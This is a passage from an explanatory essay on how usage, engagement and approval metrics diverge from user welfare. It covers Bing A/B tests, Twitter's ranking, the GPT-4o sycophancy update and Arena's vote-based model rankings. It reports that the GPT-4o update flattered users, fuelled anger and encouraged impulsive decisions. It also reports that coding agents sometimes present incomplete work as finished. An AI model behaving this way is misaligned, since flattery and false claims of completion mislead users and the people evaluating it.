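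The developers' refusal to work without AI is a strong revealed preference, and by 2026 it was probably based partly on real gains in speed. But refusal alone couldn't establish those gains, because developers in the 2025 trial who were slower with AI had been just as sure that it helped. Developers also value things other than speed. Some may prefer AI because it makes the work less tiring, and might reasonably accept working more slowly in exchange.

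### Which gaps can users see?

Use and welfare diverged for a different reason in each group of experiments. The method an analyst needs to detect the gap depends largely on whether users know about it.

| Reason for the gap | Do users know? | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-control | Mostly | Offering limits and seeing who sets them |
| Social pressure | Often | Asking what people would pay for everyone to quit |
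| Flattery | Probably not | Comparing the advice with an outside judgement |
| Misjudged benefit | No | Timing the work with and without the tool |

People with self-control problems mostly anticipate them. In *Digital Addiction*, the control group underestimated its future use by only about 4 percent. A user who expects to waste an hour a day on an app can account for this in the price she states for giving it up, so her price may already reflect much of the loss. Social pressure can keep students on an app even when none of them is making a mistake, because each is better off staying if the others stay. An agreement among her friends might help such a student, but a time limit on her own phone wouldn't.

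When AI flatters users or they misjudge its benefit, their own valuation of it includes the error. A developer who wrongly thinks AI saves her a fifth of her time will ask for more money to give it up than one who knows it slows her down, even if the offer is real. A survey that finds AI to be worth \$98 a month can't separate real benefit from mistaken belief.

Experience corrects these errors only if it lets people compare the options. Google users who tried Bing could compare the two, and many changed their minds. METR's developers worked both with and without AI for months, but never did the same task both ways. At the end they were still almost as optimistic as at the start.

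## What happens when a product is tuned to usage and approval?

The developers METR studied overrated a tool that nobody had tuned to their opinion of it. Many companies do tune their products, releasing whichever version people use most or rate highest. This also selects for anything that makes people overuse or overrate the product, so a rating that was once a fair guide to quality can become a poor one. People often call this Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart.

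### Selecting for the noise

Suppose a company builds 100 versions of a chatbot and releases the one with the highest user rating. A version's rating is its helpfulness plus its flattery. The two vary independently, and each follows a normal curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Across all 100 versions, the rating is a decent guide to helpfulness, with a correlation of 0.71. But the winner probably owes its place partly to flattery. If its rating is $R$, and $\sigma_h$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of helpfulness and flattery, its expected helpfulness is

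$$E[h \mid R] = \frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_h^2 + \sigma_f^2}\,R,$$

which in this case is half of the rating.

Now suppose the company notices that flattery raises ratings and starts testing a much wider range of flattery levels, tripling their standard deviation.

| | Flattery varies as much as helpfulness | Flattery varies three times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between rating and helpfulness | 0.71 | 0.32 |
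| Winner's expected rating | 3.5 | 7.9 |
| Winner's expected helpfulness | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| Winner's expected flattery | 1.8 | 7.1 |

The second winner is rated more than twice as high as the first but is less than half as helpful. An automatic process that keeps whatever scores well would have the same effect without anyone intending it.

Both winners are still more helpful than the average version, so selecting on a noisy rating does some good if the noise is harmless. But if each unit of flattery harms users half as much as a unit of helpfulness benefits them, the first winner is 0.9 units better for them than the average version, and the second is 2.8 units worse.

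### A bug that raised revenue

At Bing, two important metrics once improved because the product got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test, an experiment that randomly divides users between two versions of a product. A bug gave one group very poor search results, and queries per user rose by over 10 percent and revenue per user by over 30 percent. Bing's executives had made its share of all searches and its revenue per search their main long-term goals, so the bug looked like a success.

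People who didn't find what they wanted searched again. They also clicked more ads, which had become more relevant compared with the bad results around them. Kohavi and colleagues compare this to a shop that raises its prices and earns more until its customers go elsewhere.

To find a better measure, they split the number of queries per month into three parts:

$$\text{queries} = \text{users} \times \frac{\text{sessions}}{\text{user}} \times \frac{\text{queries}}{\text{session}}.$$

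The number of users is uninformative in an A/B test, because the company decides how many people see each version. A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Queries per session are ambiguous, since a rise may mean people are struggling and a fall may mean they have given up. Sessions per user are easier to interpret, because satisfied people tend to come back.

For example, suppose people visit 10 times a month and make 2 queries each time, but with the bug they visit 9.6 times and make 2.3 queries each time. Total queries rise from 20 to about 22, but the drop in visits reveals the problem. Kohavi and colleagues made sessions per user a key part of how Bing judged its experiments.

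The drawback of measuring sessions per user is that the number hardly changes. Kohavi reports in *seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters* that most Bing experiments changed it by close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percent. If an experiment appeared to raise it by 2 percent, the team would suspect an error. A real improvement in quality may therefore have too small an effect on sessions per user to detect. In the web-search experiment, reversing the order of Bing's results also had little measurable effect on whether people kept using Bing.

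### What Twitter's ranking promoted

People usually visit a search engine to get something done, so a good visit is fairly easy to define. A social media feed has no such task, so its operator has to guess from people's reactions which posts they want. In April 2023, Twitter (now X) ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a post and staying on it for at least two minutes.

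*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 American users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm had chosen for each of them. The researchers also obtained the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

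| Twitter's ranking compared with the newest tweets | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the writer's political opponents | +0.24 |
| How readers felt about the other political side | −0.17 |
| How much readers wanted such tweets | +0.06 |
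| How much readers wanted such political tweets | −0.18 |

Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with this ranking than with the newest tweets first. Yet participants wanted the selected tweets only slightly more, and they wanted the selected political tweets less. Engagement was therefore a weak guide to what people wanted overall and a misleading one for politics. Without the comparison with followed accounts, the anger might only have reflected whom people had chosen to follow.

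The researchers also built a third timeline from the ten or so tweets each user most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than those in Twitter's ranking, and users felt happier after reading them. But the drop in partisanship came almost entirely from removing tweets by the other political side. Tweets attacking the user's own side became rarer, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. People given what they ask for might therefore hear less from those who disagree with them. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of less hostile ones, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

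This third timeline drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. A platform with millions of posts might find civil tweets from the other side that people would welcome. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall. They had to consider every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many.

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a newer audit, suggests that the problem depends on which kinds of engagement count. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American users in autumn 2024 and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring for others. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their stated values, with an average correlation of 0.30. The values that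 the algorithm promoted correlated negatively with users' own (−0.15). The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a second study the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but their replies fitted much less well, probably because people often reply to argue. Epstein and colleagues note that X has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post may therefore get more posts she dislikes. This explanation is plausible, but the individual engagement records came from only 149 people, and the researchers say it still needs a causal test.

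### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had a similar problem when it used people's approval to train a model. Its account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that it uses reinforcement learning to train ChatGPT's models. A model writes responses, the training process scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kinds that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

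For an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

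The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who talked to the model and judged its behaviour, said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update despite these impressions because users had responded well.

The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was behaving badly and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from that week, reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The company promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let some volunteers try models early, and to block a release over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

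OpenAI's update shows that a model can do well in an A/B test and still be bad enough to withdraw within days. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people preferred the sycophantic model, which suggests that the favourable test result was not due to chance. It is unclear how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, because the update included several changes at once and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment.

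The wider public may have objected so quickly to a model that test users had liked because people began to compare answers. People in an A/B test usually see only their own conversations. In the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) mention a user who jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" and was told by ChatGPT that the idea had potential. Praise for your own business plan is pleasant and may seem deserved, but it means little once you see ChatGPT praise the soggy cereal cafe too.

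### Return visits rose too

Bing's preferred measure would not have revealed this problem. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people who tested the April version were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day. Bad search results give people a reason to leave, but flattery makes each visit more enjoyable even if the advice is worse.

The withdrawal also didn't remove all of the flattery. OpenAI went back to a version from late March because it wanted to keep that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic, and the March version was one of them.

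GPT-4o's training had relied on user preferences well before April. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), which reproduces a Wall Street Journal report, describes how ChatGPT showed people pairs of answers millions of times a day and how OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions that relied heavily on this data improved little in science or reasoning on OpenAI's own tests, but Arena's voters loved them. Daily use rose so much that one person who worked on the model called it a "wow" bump. Some employees had warned that relying too much on these signals could make the model unsafe.

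The average also hides effects on a small group. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of its users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. A test with 10,000 users would include about seven such users. If a new version made all seven much worse and they used it far more as a result, average engagement would rise slightly and nothing in the figures would look wrong.

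Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. They also describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Neither finding proves that ChatGPT caused the harm, since people who are already unwell or lonely may use it more, but heavy use was not a sign that these people were doing well.

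OpenAI says it then adjusted its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. GPT-5 was less agreeable, which helps explain the protests when it replaced GPT-4o. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals". He believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of this approach and could now benefit from it.

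The pressure continued into 2026. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) says ChatGPT missed a target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025. Fortune (2026) reports that people who still preferred GPT-4o in February disliked its successor partly because of new safeguards, some of which discouraged social relationships with the model. A company that reduces emotional dependence on its product should expect some of its most attached users to rate the product lower.

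According to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026), 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI in June for records on sycophancy, user retention and other subjects. Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant* reports that eight states have sued the company over ChatGPT's safety.

### Looking at when people return

The April update raised daily return visits, but a later return may mean something different from one the next morning. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose using the timing of visits to separate what is useful to people from what merely pulls them back. They assume that an enjoyable but useless session makes people more likely to return for a short while, and that a useful one has a weaker but longer-lasting effect. In their model, a person's rate of visits at time $t$ is

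$$\lambda(t) = \mu + \sum_{t' < t}\left[\alpha_1\beta_1 e^{-\beta_1(t-t')} + \alpha_2\beta_2 e^{-\beta_2(t-t')}\right],$$

where the sum covers all past visits and $\mu$ is the rate at which she would visit anyway. Each past visit prompts an average of $\alpha_1$ further visits through impulse and $\alpha_2$ through usefulness, and both numbers depend on what she saw. The effect of impulse fades faster, so $\beta_1$ is larger than $\beta_2$.

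Suppose impulse fades over about half a day and usefulness over about ten days ($\beta_1 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 0.1$ per day). The table compares a session of celebrity gossip with a useful lesson.

| | Gossip | Lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Return visits prompted by impulse | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Return visits prompted by usefulness | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Total within one day | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Total after the first day | 0.14 | 0.38 |

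Each session prompts half a visit in total. A platform would promote gossip if it measured next-day returns and lessons if it measured later visits.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, if people behave like this and some technical conditions hold, records of visits are enough to separate the two effects. They tested their method only in simulations with artificial data, where it greatly increased usefulness to users.

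The bigger uncertainty is whether a lasting effect indicates usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues, who all worked at Meta, leave long-term addiction out of the model. If a lonely person returns to a flattering chatbot for months because she has come to depend on it, the method would count her visits as evidence that it helps her. The method still relies on an assumption about what people value, and that assumption seems more reasonable for a news site than for a companion that people get attached to.

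### Asking people, and discounting some clicks

Platforms can also ask people directly what they want. Few users answer surveys or press a "show less" button, so platforms have too little of this feedback to rank every post with it. Smitha Milli, Luca Belli and Moritz Hardt proposed using explicit feedback as an anchor for interpreting common signals such as clicks. In an earlier version of the Twitter audit, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) describe the idea as optimizing for passive engagement only as far as it agrees with and predicts what people say they want.

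If people press "show less" on 1 in 200 posts that they linger over but only 1 in 5,000 that they share, lingering is weaker evidence than sharing that someone values a post, and the ranking should give it less weight. This approach is better at estimating whether people value a post than how much they value it. It also depends on who presses the button and why.

There is some evidence that platforms can use surveys about individual posts without losing users. The published Twitter audit cites a workshop where 18 experts from seven large platforms agreed that using these surveys can improve retention. This is the judgement of insiders, and it doesn't establish that users were better off.

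The GPT-4o update shows that explicit feedback, such as a thumbs-up, can fail too. Negative feedback may be more reliable. OpenAI writes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas people may give a thumbs-up because an answer helped them or because it praised them. Feedback also depends on what people are asked. Someone who enjoyed a flattering answer might still say no if asked whether they wanted ChatGPT to praise everyone's ideas.

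An easier fix is to stop counting every click as a success. In *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) study "tolerance", where someone opens a video out of curiosity, realizes she doesn't want it and watches for a while anyway. In surveys of 6,644 and 3,864 people, respondents often described doing this and said it wasted their time and reduced their trust. In records from shopping and short-video platforms, people with more of these interactions were less active, though people who were losing interest for other reasons might also click more carelessly.

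Better evidence comes from an experiment on a video platform with millions of users. Zou and colleagues changed the training data so that videos people merely tolerated no longer counted as fully wanted, and next-day retention rose by up to 0.67 percent. This suggests that the old system had counted some unwanted viewing as interest, and that correcting this was good for business. But a similar measure had favoured the flattering version of GPT-4o, so higher retention is only indirect evidence that people were better off.

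### Finding what a few people love

A click doesn't record how much someone cares about an item, even when it reflects a real preference. In *The Fault in Our Recommendations*, Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar (2024) model a platform that recommends two items at each visit. Everyone finds popular items mildly valuable, while niche items are very valuable to a few people and slightly worse than nothing to everyone else. A platform that maximizes engagement shows only popular items, because a user who picks a niche item they love counts no more than one who picks a popular item they mildly like.

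Besbes and colleagues propose starting with one item of each kind and dropping the niche item if the user doesn't seem interested. For a platform that cares almost as much about the next visit as about this one, this policy raises average utility by 53 percent and reduces engagement by only 0.12 percent. For a platform that cares only about the current visit, it reduces engagement by 10.6 percent.

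The size of the gain depends largely on the assumptions. If popular items are worth 1 unit each, users of the popular-only platform get about 1.86 units per visit, counting the random part of their tastes. If 1 percent of users value niche items at 99 units, finding those users adds about 1 unit to the average, which is roughly the 53 percent gain. The gain would be smaller if tastes were less extreme. The platform loses little engagement because those users already chose something on 84 percent of their visits, and because it soon stops showing niche items to people who ignore them.

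## How does a chatbot arena turn votes into a ranking?

A vote between two chatbot answers, like a click, records which one someone preferred but not how strongly. Arena combines many of these votes into one score per model. Its method removes several influences that distort usage figures, but the scores still depend on who votes, what they ask and which other models are included.

### From prompt to vote

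Arena shows a visitor answers to her request from two unnamed models and reveals their names after she votes. The site picks the two models at random and discards the vote if the conversation mentioned the name of a model or its developer (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024).

Most battles are short. The first 243,000 averaged 1.3 turns, with answers averaging about 270 tokens. Visitors can also pick models to chat with by name, but LMArena, as the company was then called, said those votes don't affect the ranking.

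By January 2024, about 90,000 people had voted on about 50 models. In October 2026, Arena claimed tens of millions of monthly visitors, according to *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Arena also sells evaluations to AI developers and other companies, a business that had reached \$100 million in annualized revenue by June, according to Constantin's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

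### What random pairing removes and what it leaves

Since both answers are free and unnamed, price and brand can't directly influence an Arena vote, and voters have no default model to override. Arena also picks the models at random, so any two models get a similar mix of people and requests on average. On OpenRouter, by contrast, programmers may send their hardest problems to the strongest models and easy ones to cheap models, so a strong model could fail more often than a weak one.

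That mix may still be unusual. Chiang and colleagues expected most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. They also found that results vary greatly with the request. They gave GPT-4 and an open model, Llama 2, 30 requests on each of several topics and had another language model judge the answers. GPT-4 won 97 percent of the time on programming games in Python, but only 53 percent on recommending films. GPT-4 would therefore win 75 percent of battles if half of all requests were about games and half about films, but only 62 percent if a fifth were about games and the rest about films.

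By early 2024 more than a million people had visited the site, but fewer than a tenth had voted, partly because the site also offered ordinary chat. Voluntary voting can exaggerate differences between models. Suppose one model is clearly better on 20 requests out of 100, its rival is clearly better on 10, and the other 70 are hard to call. The first model wins 67 percent of the votes if people vote only when the difference is clear, but 55 percent if everyone votes and the hard cases split evenly.

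Voters may also decide quickly. To check their judgement, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students to judge 160 battles that users had already voted on and to verify the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per battle. The students agreed with the original voters 73 to 83 percent of the time and with each other 79 to 90 percent of the time. The researchers attributed most of this gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

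These agreement rates are only weak evidence that individual votes are careful, because the battles compared GPT-4 Turbo with much weaker models. The voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo 76 to 81 percent of the time, and the students preferred it 83 to 89 percent of the time. If every judgement named a winner, people with those preference rates would agree in 67 to 75 percent of battles even if their choices were otherwise unrelated. The test does show that voters can identify a much better model.

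### From votes to scores

Arena calculates its ranking with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor one score and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two scores. If models A and B have scores $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the chance that a voter prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{\theta_A}}{e^{\theta_A}+e^{\theta_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B)}}.$$

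This is McFadden's logit formula with two options, and a model's score corresponds to its mean utility. The fitted scores are the ones that make the recorded votes most probable. Arena shows new and highly rated models more often, so Chiang and colleagues give each vote on a frequently shown pair less weight, which makes every pair count equally.

The basic example in *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, uses only the names of the two models in each battle and the winner. Scores calculated this way don't reflect who voted, what they asked or how strongly they felt.

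As with utility, only differences between scores matter. If every model improved by the same amount, the scores wouldn't change, so they don't show whether even the leader's answers are good enough to use. Having one score per model lets Arena compare models that have rarely been paired. If A beats B 64 percent of the time and B beats C 64 percent of the time, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76 percent of the time.

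Arena reports the scores on the scale of Elo ratings, which come from chess. On this scale, a model with a lead of $d$ points wins with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

| Lead in points | Chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50.3% |
| 15 | 52.2% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Arena originally used the Elo method, which adjusts two models' scores after each battle. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, note that scores updated this way keep fluctuating, whereas scores fitted to all the votes at once approach the true scores, if those exist. With an update size of 32, which some analysts use, a single battle between equally rated models opens a gap of 32 points.

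### Fifteen points in the top ten

That is more than twice the 15-point gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 first in the overall ranking with 1507 points and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 tenth with 1492.

A 15-point lead means voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 to Muse Spark 1.1 about 52 percent of the time. Suppose voters pick no winner in 32 of 100 battles, as in the sample that Fradkin and colleagues studied, and each of those battles counts as half a win for each model. Claude would then win 36 battles and lose 32.

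Both scores had a margin of error of 5 points, so the difference between these two models was probably real. Many other differences in the top ten were too small to be sure of. Chiang and colleagues rank a model by counting the models clearly ahead of it. One model is clearly ahead of another if the low end of its score range is above the high end of the other's. With the published margins, six of the ten would share first place and Muse Spark 1.1 would rank fourth.

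Claude Fable 5 cost \$50 per million output tokens, nearly twelve times as much as Muse Spark 1.1 at \$4.25. Votes don't reflect this difference, so they are useful for measuring appeal apart from price. But the top model may be a poor buy for someone whose requests resemble the average one on Arena.

The gaps can be much larger for other requests. In the same week, Claude Fable 5 was eighth in a separate ranking for building web pages, 168 points behind OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which means voters would prefer GPT-6 Astra's page about 72 percent of the time. A model with a small overall lead may be far ahead on some tasks and far behind on others.

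The score also averages over good and bad answers from the same model. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model rate the accuracy of every answer in their sample. Differences between the models' averages accounted for only 9 percent of the variation in these ratings, and the rest was among answers from the same model.

### Slight majorities and strong minorities

Averaging votes across people doesn't account for how strongly each person prefers a model. Suppose 60 of 100 voters slightly prefer model A to model B, and having A instead of B is worth one unit to each of them. The other 40 strongly prefer B, and having B instead of A is worth five units to each. If everyone votes for the answer they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the votes and leads by 70 rating points. But giving everyone A instead of B would benefit the majority by 60 units in total and harm the minority by 200.

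If B were worth only one extra unit to each person in the minority, the votes would be the same, but A would produce more total value. More votes wouldn't show which case was real.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. If the developer trains the chatbot on users' votes, it will mention the grant less. Most users benefit slightly, but the poorer students may not learn how they could afford college. The paper also proves that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

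Votes can still partly reflect how strongly people feel, because people with weak preferences may choose less consistently. Suppose each person's votes follow the logit formula, with a utility difference of 0.2 for the 60 people who prefer A and 3 for the 40 who prefer B. The majority would then vote for A 55 percent of the time and the minority would vote for B 95 percent of the time, so B would win about 65 percent of the votes.

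Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry ranking matches the ranking by average utility if differences between people act like random noise that is equally large for every option. That condition may be roughly true when some models are simply more capable than others, but it is less plausible for a chatty style that some people love and others hate.

Giving more weight to strong preferences would also have problems. It requires a common scale for comparing how strongly different people value things, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

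### When one score can't fit the votes

Sometimes no set of scores can represent the results, even if every voter is consistent. Suppose voters fall into three groups of equal size.

| Group | Favourite | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | A | B | C |
| Students | B | C | A |
| Novelists | C | A | B |

Programmers and novelists prefer A to B, so A beats B with two thirds of the votes. B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. A single score per model cannot put A above B, B above C, and C above A. The Bradley–Terry model fits these votes best by giving all three the same score, which predicts that each has an even chance of winning any battle.

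Scores can also contradict the votes when there is no cycle. Suppose 60 voters rank the models A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A.

| | Votes won against A | Against B | Against C | Average | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| B | 40% | | 100% | 70% | +53 |
| C | 40% | 0% | | 20% | −216 |

A gets 60 percent of the votes against B and 60 percent against C, but B gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to C. The scores wrongly imply that B would beat A 58 percent of the time.

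This happens because the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, named after an eighteenth-century French mathematician. An option's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another option. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings are always the same when people differ in ways the data don't record, provided that every pair comes up equally often. The reason is that the best-fitting scores make each model's predicted wins equal its actual wins. If $w_{jk}$ is the share of votes that model $j$ wins against model $k$, and we pretend that each model also ties with itself ($w_{jj} = 1/2$), then

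$$\sum_k \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_j-\theta_k)}} = \sum_k w_{jk}.$$

The left side rises with $\theta_j$, so a model with a higher average share of the votes must have a higher score.

The order of A and B can therefore depend on which other models are in the ranking. With only A and B, A would lead by 70 points. Once C is added, B leads by 53, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A developer's model could lose first place because another company released a third model.

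The scores can disagree with both majority votes and total value, even when those two agree on every pair. Suppose the 60 voters value A at 10, B at 1 and C at 0, while the other 40 value B at 2, C at 1 and A at 0. A has the highest average value, 6 against 1.4 for B, and beats both B and C by majority vote, but B still gets the highest score. However, nobody ranks B last, which might matter to a company choosing one model for all its customers.

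Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest estimating a range of utilities for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on votes from some raters who judged helpfulness and others who judged harmlessness. The answers themselves explained 89 percent of the estimated variation in utility when they used only the helpfulness votes, 77 percent when they used only the harmlessness votes, and 53 percent when they mixed the two. Their method therefore detected that raters were using different standards without being given that information, although it couldn't have identified the standards.

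### How well does the ranking fit individual voters?

One way to look for such differences on Arena is to rank the models separately for each frequent voter. Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) did this in *Personalized Benchmarking*, using an early set of votes covering 20 models. Only 115 of the 13,383 voters had taken part in at least 25 battles. With Bradley–Terry scores, the average correlation between these people's rankings and the overall one was 0.04, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The correlation was below 0.1 for 57 percent of them. With Elo scores, the average was 0.43.

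Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is misleading for most users, but the 115 voters they studied submitted an average of only 59 different requests each. Each battle involves two models, so a typical voter saw each model about six times. A personal ranking based on so few battles would have been unreliable even if the voter shared everyone else's tastes.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose all voters have the same tastes, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Estimating a win rate from six battles adds an error with a standard deviation of about 20 points. The correlation between a person's observed win rates and the true ones would then be about

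$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{15^2+20^2}} = 0.6.$$

The Elo result of 0.43 is therefore much weaker evidence of different tastes than it seems. The Bradley–Terry result is too low for this kind of noise alone to explain, but it comes from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that the Bradley–Terry model is more sensitive to individual preferences. It may also be more sensitive to small samples, since a chatbot that wins all of its few battles in one person's votes has no finite best-fitting score. Splitting each person's votes in half and comparing the two rankings would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

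They found some evidence that the differences are systematic. Using the topics people asked about and their writing style, they predicted individual Elo scores with 35 percent less error than by assuming everyone matched the average, and Bradley–Terry scores with 12 percent less. However, they tested this on only 18 people and chose their predictor's design partly by how well it did on the same 18, which probably made it look better than it was.

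Fradkin and colleagues fitted a statistical model to far more votes and also found that people's tastes differ. They predict that choosing among ten language models' answers based on both the request and the user's tastes would beat the best single model 65 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent based on the request alone. Someone choosing a model for herself should probably use the ranking to make a shortlist and then try a few on her own work.

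### Ranking agents without pairwise votes

Comparing two answers side by side is practical when they are short, but much harder when an agent spends an hour building a program. For these longer tasks, Arena has replaced pairwise votes with a randomized experiment. It assigns each session a random model, measures how the work went, and compares each model's average result with the average across all models. In one week it recorded 160,480 tasks, and the most common type was writing code.

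The first version of this ranking combined five signals:

| Signal | What counts in the model's favour |
|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user approves the result |
| Praise and complaints | The user praises the work more often than she complains |
| Steerability | The user accepts the agent's attempt to correct a mistake |
| Error recovery | The agent recovers quickly after a failed command |
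| Tool hallucination | The agent doesn't try to use tools that don't exist |

Arena updated the signals in November 2026 and introduced an Agent Arena Index. Random assignment again prevents users from giving the hard tasks to the strongest models. But each user now sees only one model's work per session, as in the A/B test of the GPT-4o update, so she can't compare two models' work on the same task.

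The first three signals also depend on what users notice. Arena reports that agents sometimes present incomplete work as finished, and a user who doesn't check may approve it. In October, IT之家 reported that Arena had added an alignment ranking, which checks whether models falsely say they have completed a task, do things nobody asked for, or attribute statements to the wrong source. Arena had launched a ranking in July that considers factual accuracy as well as votes.

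Combining signals still requires weighing one benefit against another. The original agent ranking averaged the five results, so a model could make up for lower user approval by recovering faster from failed commands, whether or not users would have accepted that trade.

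## Do arena voters reward accuracy or presentation?

An Arena vote records which answer someone preferred, but not why. Stronger models tend to make fewer mistakes and to write longer answers with more headings and lists. When the longer answer wins, the voter may have liked its length or its accuracy. This is an omitted-variable problem, like price endogeneity. An analyst who compares votes with length alone will attribute some of accuracy's effect to length. A ranking that doesn't adjust for style has the reverse problem, because each model's score includes the votes it wins through layout.

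### Adding style to the ranking

In August 2024, OpenAI's small, cheap GPT-4o-mini shared sixth place on Arena with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although many users' experience suggested that Claude was better. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the research group that then ran the site tried to separate style from substance. It added four terms to the Bradley–Terry model, so that the chance of model A beating model B became

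$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta_A-\theta_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k)}}.$$

Here $z_k$ is the difference between the two answers on style feature $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is how strongly votes respond to it. For length, LMSYS divided the difference in tokens by the two answers' combined length, then rescaled the result. Twenty extra tokens therefore count for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520.

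| Feature | Effect with all four features included | Effect with length left out |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.111 |
| Headers | 0.024 | 0.044 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.056 |

Length mattered far more than formatting. Between equally strong models, one unit of the rescaled length difference raises the chance of winning from 50 to 56 percent, while one unit of the list difference raises it to less than 51 percent. The last column shows omitted-variable bias. Lists seem more than three times as important when length is left out, because answers with lists tend to be longer.

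The adjustment changed many models' ranks:

| Model | Rank on all requests | Rank on hard requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 → 1 | 1 → 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 → 4 | 2 → 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 → 6 | 4 → 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 → 10 | 14 → 7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 → 11 | 4 → 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 → 18 | 5 → 13 |

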